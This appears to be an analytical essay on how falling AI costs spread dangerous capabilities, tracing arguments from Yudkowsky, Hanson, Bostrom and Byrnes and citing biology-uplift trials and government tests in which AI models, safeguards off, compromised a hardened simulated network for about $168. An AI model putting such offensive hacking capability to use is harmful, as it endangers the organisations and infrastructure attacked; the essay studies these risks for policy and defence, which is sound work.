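A customer can rent a model as soon as its developer sells access to it, without owning any chips. The customer sends requests over the internet and pays by the token. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists that model at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. An agent that read five million tokens and wrote one million would cost $20 with Kimi and $40 with Opus. But the seller can monitor the customer, refuse some requests or close the account, so a criminal might prefer a worse model that runs on their own machine.

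*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores with AI on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

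In their best-known example, the price fell faster than the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents a question, more than 700 times less. A steady 13-fold annual fall would have cut the price only about 47-fold over that period.

The annual fall in *The Price of Progress* is slower, at five- to tenfold, partly because its data start in April 2024 and leave out the earliest price cuts. The paper also found that the rate depends on the level of ability. The price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year for the best-performing models, but only 1.7-fold for the weakest group. If that pattern is general, the price of an ability falls fastest soon after the ability first appears, when the fewest people have prepared for it.

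These prices don't directly measure how much computation a task takes. Competition can lower prices by cutting sellers' profits, even if the task takes just as much computation, and a shortage of chips can raise prices even as models become more efficient. Epoch AI found in 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

Long reasoning runs can make answers more expensive even as tokens get cheaper. A model that charges $10 per million tokens and writes 1,000 tokens costs one cent per answer. If its successor charges only $2 but reasons for 20,000 tokens, each answer costs four cents. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analyzed more than 21,000 posted prices and found that token prices, adjusted for model quality, roughly halved each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices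 fell.

This is much smaller than a 13-fold fall. Much of the difference is probably because Roodman follows the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market. Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the annual rate by two-thirds of the estimated fall.

People content with last year's AI capability now pay far less for it, while those who always want the best answer may pay more, and both trends can continue together. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of testing models on its benchmarks stayed flat or rose, reaching thousands of dollars for some models on one programming test. A dangerous ability that needs long reasoning could therefore be available to rent on the day of its release but too expensive to use on a large scale.

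The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because those companies' own models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of capability. This is persuasive for ordinary customers, but it does not apply to people who want a model because nobody can supervise its use.

### What a software explosion would change

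The lags and prices above come from a period in which methods spread fairly quickly and companies sold their best models soon after building them. Neither would necessarily be true in a software explosion. Suppose that AI researchers make the leader's training methods 1,000 times as efficient within six months, while the number of chips stays the same. The result for a firm with a hundredth of the leader's compute would depend on what got out:

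| What the firm obtains | Its position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The leader has 100,000 times its effective compute, up from 100 times |
| The methods | It can train with 10 times the effective compute that the leader had before the explosion |
| The weights | It has the leader's model at once, but can run only about a hundredth as many copies |
| Paid access | It can do whatever the leader allows, at the leader's price |

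Leading developers would have more reason than now to keep everything secret. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders could use their better models to make further improvements, and Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same. A leader could also stop selling its best model and use the chips for research, which would deprive competitors of outputs to train on. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 expected companies or governments to do something like this.

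Faster progress would widen the efficiency gap between developers even if the lag in months stayed the same. When efficiency rises tenfold a year, a developer four months behind has about half the leader's efficiency. If it rises 1,000-fold in six months, a developer four months behind has one hundredth of the leader's efficiency.

Secrets get out when staff change jobs, when someone steals them, or when other people have the same idea. A written method is much easier to steal than a terabyte of weights. But a thousandfold gain in efficiency would probably consist of many separate improvements, so stealing one might only double a developer's efficiency. Other developers might benefit more from learning that such a gain was possible, since they would then know the search was worth the cost.

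Those developers might also repeat the search with their own AI researchers. If open-weight models stayed four months behind, then four months after the leader's models could automate AI research, anyone could download models that could too. The developers would have far fewer chips for experiments than the leader, so how much of its progress they could reproduce depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, which the available studies haven't settled.

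## How the worry about cheap dangerous AI developed

People worried about cheap, dangerous AI long before anyone spent millions of dollars training a model. Many writers on AI risk first thought the main obstacle to building it was a lack of insight, so a few clever people with ordinary computers could succeed. Once very large training runs started to work, these writers came to see hardware and money as the main obstacles, which would mean that only large organisations could build dangerous AI, at least for a while. Since 2025, some have moved partly back towards their earlier view.

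### Seed AI and the mad-science law

Yudkowsky was not worried at first. In 1996 he wrote that "our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are", according to *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*. His early work was about "seed AI", a program that would redesign itself after people wrote the first version. He has since declared everything he wrote in or before 2002 obsolete. By 2006 he thought that a self-improving AI with badly chosen goals could kill everyone.

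That year he drafted a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which seems to contain the first statement of "Moore's Law of Mad Science": every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point. (Some later accounts date it about ten years too late.) The law is a joke, but it sums up a serious argument about computing power:

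1. Someone who understood intelligence deeply could build an AI on modest hardware.
2. With faster hardware, less understanding is enough, because trial and error can fill the gaps. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with no understanding at all.
3. Faster hardware doesn't make it any easier to give an AI safe goals.
4. As hardware gets cheaper, people who don't understand what they are building therefore become more likely to succeed.

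In this account, understanding was scarce and computing power was becoming cheap. The third step looks weaker now, because developers use a lot of computing power to test their models and train them to behave well. Nobody knows how well those methods will work on much more capable AI.

A small calculation shows why a drop of one point could matter. Suppose that IQ follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that there are 8 billion people, and that destroying the world currently takes an IQ of 190:

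| Years from now | Minimum IQ | People who reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 8 |
| 15 | 180 | 390 |
| 30 | 170 | 12,000 |
| 45 | 160 | 250,000 |

The minimum IQ falls linearly, but the number of people above it grows about 30,000-fold. Nobody has measured this minimum, and IQ scores this high mean little. The rate of decline also can't have been constant, since extending it back to the year 1000 gives a minimum of more than 800.

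Destroying the world also takes materials, and a genius without plutonium can't build a nuclear bomb. Yudkowsky answered that the materials for AI were already everywhere, in phones and even dishwashers. He compared this to a world where cars and ships ran on enriched uranium before the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. People in that world would have been safe only because they didn't know how to build a bomb. He therefore saw little use in restricting supercomputers, because he expected laptops to match them soon and didn't expect the best researchers to need them.

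### The debate with Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson, who wrote for the same blog, argued there about whether a small team with the right idea could overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011.

Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers combining their own deep insights with published ones to write an AI that could reprogram itself, a scenario he described with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In 2011 he guessed that this would take about ten more insights, each comparable to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of cause and effect. He saw hardware as hardly an obstacle and suspected that even a desktop computer from 1996 might support a mind about as formidable as a human one, though he admitted he had no real numbers to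 support this.

Hanson responded with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart foresaw developments decades ahead, and his team's tools were helping it build better ones, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and did not overtake other groups. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

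Hanson thought much the same about minds. Yudkowsky believed that an AI with a good enough architecture could learn the rest for itself, but Hanson thought brains are powerful mainly because of how much they contain. He compared them to New York. Someone could lay out a better-designed city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's power comes from everything already in it. He thought an AI would somehow have to get its content from people. Accumulated knowledge was therefore the scarce input in his view, and no basement team could gather enough of it alone.

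They also disagreed about how easily improvements would spread. Hanson said that early humans displaced their rivals almost completely, but early farmers took over only about half of the farming world, and neighbours who copied them farmed the rest. He said the first industrial regions gained even less because knowledge had become harder to contain. Yudkowsky replied that AI projects wrote their own code and could hardly use anything that another project's program had learned, so a self-improving AI would keep its gains. He preferred the example of the human brain, noting that chimpanzees have nearly all the same brain areas in smaller sizes but don't do science.

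Hanson and Yudkowsky both made some concessions. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's AI would have to become more than twenty orders of magnitude more capable in about a week. Yudkowsky said he expected some years of slower progress first, and that his argument would work just as well if the explosion lasted two years instead of a week. Hanson pointed out that the world might then have a year to notice the AI and destroy it.

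In 2011 Hanson described a case in which a sudden lead was possible after all. A computer simulation of a scanned brain would do nothing useful until it was correct, and then it would work as well as a person. If computers were cheap by then, which he thought unlikely, the first team to get it right could run a great many copies at once.

Yudkowsky's method changed more than his conclusion. In 2008 he wrote that mathematics couldn't predict the course of an intelligence explosion and that he would stick to qualitative predictions. Hanson complained that the growth mathematics Yudkowsky did use left out diminishing returns. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky wanted both sides to write down curves for the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking ability comes from investing thinking ability in better minds or faster computers. Each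 side could then say which of the other's curves were inconsistent with history. Economists now estimate a narrower version of these returns, the returns to research on AI software.

### Overhang

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had mentioned that computer hardware was far ahead of AI theory. If someone found the right program, it might think much faster than a person from the start, or spread to thousands of machines within minutes. People call such underused computing power an overhang. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford turned the idea into an argument about timing.

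Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, began with a common forecast that computers as powerful as a human brain would be cheap within a few decades, that the software would follow within about twenty years, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attacked the prediction about software, because people could have fast enough computers without knowing how to program them. In his summary of the argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg grants that the critics may be right and asks what would happen then.

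If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine. They then have little computing power left to run more copies, so the intelligence explosion can't go much faster than hardware improves. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers search for the missing ideas, and the first AI can run in many copies as soon as it works.

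Suppose the largest project can afford to run one copy of a human-level AI in 2040, and the computing power it can afford doubles every two years. If the software isn't ready until 2050, the project can run 32 copies at once, or almost 33,000 if it isn't ready until 2070.

People who think the software is very hard should therefore expect a later but sharper explosion. Sandberg found it difficult to argue coherently for a late, smooth one. As in the mad-science law, insight is scarce and hardware is cheap, but here delay is also dangerous, because the overhang would grow during decades of disappointing research. Sandberg considered deliberately slowing Moore's law and asked who would want to do that.

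The argument works only if the software arrives all at once. If it improved a little each year, people would use the spare hardware to run weaker AI, and the last improvement would bring no great jump. Sandberg's evidence for a software bottleneck was that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of computer scientists had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. This suggests that ideas were scarce, but not that only one was missing.

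### Easy nukes and a falling price

Bostrom made a more general case, about any technology, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck.

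Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it turned out that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take a large industrial plant to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have caused a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Deterrence would not have stopped everyone, because a large population will always include somebody hateful, desperate or reckless enough to do it. If one person in a million were, there would be 8,000 such people today.

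Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no global authority can solve problems that states fail to solve together, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than ten years.

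In the thought experiment, the bomb is cheap as soon as someone discovers it. The mad-science law adds that the price of dangerous technology falls over time. A weapon that only ten governments can afford today may be within reach of a criminal gang in thirty years, without any further discovery that anyone would recognise as a black ball. A careful civilisation might hope to leave the worst balls in Bostrom's urn, but if the law holds, it would also have to worry about technologies it has already discovered.

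Defences can get cheaper too, but the law doesn't include them. Yudkowsky argued in the 2006 draft that attacks usually come before defences. His examples were that handguns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and that armies used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine. The smallpox example also supports the case for defence, since vaccination eventually eradicated the disease.

### Money becomes the scarce input

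At about the time of Bostrom's paper, large training runs began to make computing power look like the scarce resource. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws showing that a language model's prediction error fell smoothly as its training compute grew. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody could train a model on this scale in a basement, so people concerned about AI turned their attention to the few companies that could pay to do it. Governments could also count chips and data centres, and the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP reflects this way of thinking.

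Yudkowsky's views on regulation changed as well. In the 2016 interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told Horgan that no law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. In 2023 he called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs. According to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he wanted governments to be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. Such a moratorium makes sense only if dangerous AI will need a large data centre for at least some years, which is nearly the opposite of what he wrote in 2006.

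Several older predictions have done badly since large training runs began. In 2010 the Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight and wouldn't be solved by Moore's law. A year later Yudkowsky said that AI needed good researchers and good methods, and that adding more computers wouldn't work. Companies then used far more computing power, and it worked very well. Yudkowsky was partly right about insight, since Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured gain in efficiency up to 2023 to two changes. But both changes helped mainly in large runs, so a small team with little computing power would have gained little from them.

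His claim that AI projects can't use what other projects' programs have learned has held up less well. Developers now routinely download a trained network and build on it, or train a small model on a larger model's outputs.

In the 2006 draft he also described an AI that goes from below the level of a "village idiot" to beyond Einstein in about a month. He thought the gap between the two was tiny on the scale of possible minds, though he didn't expect AI to follow exactly that path. Language models have been between those two levels for years, better than most people at some tasks and worse at others.

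Hanson was right that an AI would need an enormous amount of content from people, though he mistakenly thought it would most likely come from brain simulation. Language models get it from human writing. His prediction that improvements would leak has been fairly accurate. The leading companies keep secrets, but they are only months ahead of the best open-weight models.

Shulman and Sandberg expected that an AI that arrived as soon as the hardware allowed would leave little computing power for extra copies. That would be true if running an AI took about as much hardware as creating it. With today's methods, training a model takes far more hardware than running it, so the cluster that trained a model can run thousands of copies of it. Even the earliest possible AI would therefore come with a large overhang of computing power.

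Over the last few years, large companies were the first to make substantial progress toward very capable AI, and they did so by a different route from the one in Yudkowsky's basement scenario. This does not prove that a small team could never overtake them, and Yudkowsky set no date for his scenario.

### Back to the basement

The cheap Chinese models of early 2025 revived a milder form of the older worry. DeepSeek had trained V3 on only about 2,000 chips, so having more money seemed to protect the leading developers less than people had assumed. Still, 2,000 chips is far more than anyone would have at home. MIRI is concerned about where this trend could lead, and its proposed international agreement would restrict research into better methods as well as large training runs.

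Byrnes expects something much more abrupt. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a different kind of AI, closer to the brain, will. He thinks that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet. His evidence is that the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and that this one design, not very different from a chimpanzee's, went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Once researchers find the algorithm, he expects the following:

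- **Compute.** A single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, with less than a thousandth of the compute that went into the language models of 2022.
- **Research.** Getting from an AI that seems irrelevant to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work. He contrasts this with the "AI 2027" scenario, which has millions.
- **Time.** The same step would take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run.
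- **Builders.** Tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world could do it.

A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 23 days to do that much at full speed, close to the couple of weeks that Byrnes expects on about ten data-centre chips. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, ordinary progress would make this amount enough to match GPT-4 in three years. Byrnes expects the same small amount of compute to produce an AI that can found and run a billion-dollar company without human help.

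He agrees with Yudkowsky that insight is the scarce input but doesn't think an explosion requires AI that improves itself. He argues that by the time an AI is good enough at AI research to matter, it already has the general ability that makes it dangerous, and that self-improvement would only speed up the last stage.

Byrnes's compute figure is low even compared with the human brain. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in thirty years, 5 to 500 times his figure, and argues that biology leaves little room for improvement in energy efficiency. Byrnes bases his figure on his own views about what the brain computes, so anyone who thinks the brain does more than that has little reason to accept it.

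A different objection, in a long comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, is that before anyone has the best version of the new algorithm, someone will have a worse one that needs perhaps a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. The critic expects companies with large clusters to run it anyway and combine it with language models, so it will become useful gradually. Chess and Go programs took many years to progress from the level of weak human players to that of the best. By the critic's estimate, even AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best.

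Byrnes had anticipated part of this objection, replying that a slow takeoff needs a specific obstacle that takes a long time to remove. He can't think of one that would let the new AI do impressive things but still keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. The critic's proposed obstacle is the slow work of making the algorithm efficient, which seems plausible because researchers have spent years doing that with Transformers. In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to his post saying that the long series of efficiency gains in language models came from their dependence on data and compute, and that an AI modelled on the brain would not have the same dependence. He also corrected a footnote after a reader pointed out that Christiano had not called Yudkowsky's small-team view a failed prediction.

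Another commenter argues that a new kind of AI might come soon because many more researchers can now afford experiments that use perhaps a human lifetime's worth of computation. In 2025 a run of that size, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, cost about $200,000, and the commenter expected the price to fall to around $30,000 within five years. If one of these experiments succeeded, the result would be the late-software case that Shulman and Sandberg described, with a larger overhang than they imagined. Byrnes thinks the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs.

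Byrnes's forecasts about language models have proved less accurate. He expected them to remain ordinary research aids, like a programming library, and never to become autonomous researchers. He cited the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize, as an example of how a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time despite a large reward. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. His point about hidden ideas still holds, but the example now also suggests that existing kinds of AI might find the new algorithm first. Byrnes doubts this, and adds that the world after the discovery would be just as dangerous either way.

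Byrnes is pessimistic about regulation for the same reason Yudkowsky was in 2006. The research he fears consists of people trying out small models and publishing the results, and he can't imagine governments stopping it. He thinks knowing where all the large data centres are would help only a little. His critic expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Governments that monitored big clusters would then have some warning, whereas in Byrnes's scenario they would probably have none.

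## The argument from cheap capability to catastrophe, premise by premise

The claim that cheap AI capability leads to catastrophe depends on five premises:

1. Some fixed level of AI capability is enough to cause mass harm.
2. The cost of reaching that level keeps falling.
3. The cost eventually falls within reach of many actors.
4. Some of those actors will misuse the capability or lose control of it.
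5. Defences don't improve fast enough to prevent the harm.

The second premise is well supported, although estimates of the yearly fall in training compute range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. The third has held so far because some companies keep releasing open-weight models that are only months behind the leaders, but it could fail for a capability whose methods and weights the leader keeps secret. The other three are harder to judge because they depend on people, laboratories and computer networks as much as on AI.

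The first premise also depends on how much harm counts as mass harm. Most writers on misuse would count an attack that killed thousands of people, whereas Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population. The premise is much easier to defend at the lower threshold.

### Direct harm and dangerous successors

*The Closing Window* counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to build a model that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model that guides amateurs through making a biological weapon is directly dangerous. A model that can do AI research but knows no biology could still be dangerous because of what it might build.

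Someone who downloads an AI researcher also needs chips to run experiments and train the successor. Suppose the successor takes 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods, and a group has a hundred chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training would take more than three years at full speed. If the AI researcher found methods 30 times as efficient, training would take about 39 days. The falling compute requirement therefore helps such a group twice, because both the AI researcher and its successor take less compute to train. But the leading developer would already have run a similar AI researcher on thousands of times more chips, so it would probably build the first dangerous successor.

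The category is much larger if it includes models that people could modify. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or keep dangerous material out of its training data, but anyone with the weights can train it further.

Some dangerous capabilities may never have been expensive. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, note that some specialised biology models that take little compute to train could help weapon makers. The falling cost of training hardly matters for such models, because many groups could afford to train them from the start.

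### Absolute and relative danger

A capability is dangerous in an absolute sense if it can do great harm regardless of what capabilities others have, and in a relative sense if the harm depends on how far it exceeds what defenders can do. Helping a novice make a known virus is close to the absolute kind, because people's immune systems don't improve when AI does. Hacking is closer to the relative kind, because a program that exploits a flaw is useless against a computer whose owner has already fixed that flaw.

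OpenAI's safety policy uses a partly relative standard. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. Defenders' standards for a hardened system should rise over time, so a model that meets this definition today might not meet it in five years.

If danger depended only on how attackers' AI compared with defenders', falling costs would do no harm by themselves, because defenders would pay the lower price too and would usually have the better model first. Some people conclude that only the frontier matters, because next year's AI can defend against this year's. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. Heim and Pilz likewise suggest that leading models could find security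 flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models, but warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model.

The first premise is therefore most plausible for biology, where a fixed level of capability might stay dangerous for many years. But biology is also where people face the most obstacles that AI may not remove.

### Obstacles that AI may not remove

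The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining enriched uranium, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes as a physical bottleneck. A biological weapon needs less conspicuous materials, but making one takes practical laboratory skill, which is hard to learn from text.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with that skill. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

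Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and more people reached the intermediate steps of most tasks. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

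So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled estimate is more informative, and its upper end is fairly good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do.

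It is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026. The AI group started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and got GPT-5 only about six weeks in. Those models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and newer ones may make that mistake less often. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not estimate the worst case well, especially once people connect AI models to tools that automate laboratory work.

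But better models don't remove every obstacle. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did separate tasks, some of them simplified, instead of one continuous project. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory, get the materials and complete the whole project without attracting attention. A new trial with current models could show how far the need for skill has fallen, but it wouldn't test how hard it is to get the materials.

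### The price of a break-in

Hacking needs no laboratory, so an AI with the technical skills can do most of the job. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

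This jump from never to always is another reason not to rely on old tests of new models. The attacks were also cheap. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of $168 and about 15 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If the $168 price fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman found for several benchmarks, the same attack would cost about $13 after one year.

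A criminal could not simply have bought the same attack for $168, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A real network might be easier to enter in other ways, because it contains old machines and careless users that the simulation lacked. AISI also expects that a larger budget or a skilled human guide could improve the results.

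To cause a catastrophe rather than harm a single company, an attacker would have to disable something like a power grid, or a very large number of organisations at once. Low prices make attacking many organisations more feasible. At $168 each, attempts on 10,000 networks would cost about $1.7 million, which a successful criminal group could afford.

Safeguards like the ones AISI switched off offer little protection once a developer releases a model's weights. Moonshot therefore tried to limit what its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro learned. Its developers noticed the model's hacking ability rising during training and traced it to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). They removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material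 solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but that would make little difference to an attacker with many targets. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%, so further training added far more hacking ability than the removal took away. Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%. One developer's restraint achieves little if people can download a model that is better at hacking from another developer.

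Moonshot defends the release by arguing that its model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access also helps defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review. This is persuasive only if defenders have used the closed models during those three months, and many small organisations won't have.

### Whether someone would do it

Cheap capability is dangerous only if somebody misuses it. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry suggest judging any malicious use in three stages: whether AI could plausibly help with it, how well AI performs at it, and whether anyone is known to be using AI for it.

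Cybercrime has reached the third stage. In September 2026, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not yet risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were combining hacking software originally made for security testing with "cheap, capable open models" or with access from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

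The NCSC also found that the attackers used no new weaknesses. Cheap AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is good evidence that criminals adopt a capability once they can afford it, but weak evidence about mass harm, because most criminals want money and would not make any from a catastrophe.

Few people want to kill at random, but the more people have access to a dangerous capability, the more likely it is that one of them does. Suppose that each actor with the capability has a one in 100,000 chance per year of deciding to use it for mass harm and succeeding. With five actors, the yearly chance that at least one does so is 0.005%. With 10,000 it is about 9.5%, and with a million it is almost certain. The one in 100,000 figure is invented, but the calculation shows how a risk that is negligible when five companies have a capability can become intolerable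 when everyone has it.

The real increase might be steeper, because the first five actors would be large companies with a great deal to lose, while later ones would include people with nothing to lose. But the chance of success should fall if defenders prepare while the capability is still rare.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During that time defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Heim and Pilz call much the same interval the "critical period". For hacking, this interval has been short. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and it later measured a smaller gap.

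How long a buffer needs to be depends on how much work defenders have to do in it. If open-weight models match a new hacking ability after 7 months, but hospitals need 18 months to replace the vulnerable software, the hospitals are exposed for 11 months. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests using the buffer to train the people who run critical infrastructure, build the best AI into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

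She also proposes two ways to lengthen a buffer. One is to delay the spread of a capability, which companies already do when they keep their best models closed. But delays can be very short. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai postponed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company could use that time to test its own safeguards, but two weeks is very little time for hospitals to prepare.

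The other way to lengthen the buffer is to predict capabilities earlier. If tests in January show that models will probably be able to help novices make known viruses by June, the buffer is five months longer. Trials like the one by Hong and colleagues can help with such forecasts, as long as researchers repeat them as models improve.

Toner doesn't think governments should try to prevent a capability from spreading forever. She compares the attempt to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains a little. Her alternative could also fail if AI research became ten times faster for both leaders and followers. A seven-month buffer would then shrink to about three weeks, but hospitals would replace their software no faster than before. She writes that she wouldn't much like our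 chances if several new threats arrived within a few years.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account, in which adaptation means reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Society can do this by avoiding the harmful use, defending against it, or remedying its effects. If the harmful use is an attack on a hospital's computers, a stronger threat of prosecution might deter the attackers, better security might stop the attack, and good backups would let doctors return to work sooner.

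*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues for adaptation on the grounds that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. It cites motor vehicles as a precedent, but notes that AI spreads faster and into more parts of life. Seat belts, driving tests and traffic laws took decades to develop, and a great many people died in the meantime. Society could learn from car crashes because no single crash killed millions, whereas a very large biological attack would allow much less learning.

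### How offence and defence scale

Better AI helps both attackers and defenders, so the fifth premise depends on which side gains more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens as both sides invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment first favours the attacker and later the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

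A simplified example shows why it can happen. A program has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender search separately with equally good AI, so each has the same chance of finding any particular flaw. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender hasn't fixed:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker gets in, if the defender fixes every flaw it finds | Attacker gets in, if only 80% of fixes arrive in time |
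|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 20% | 83% | 84% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

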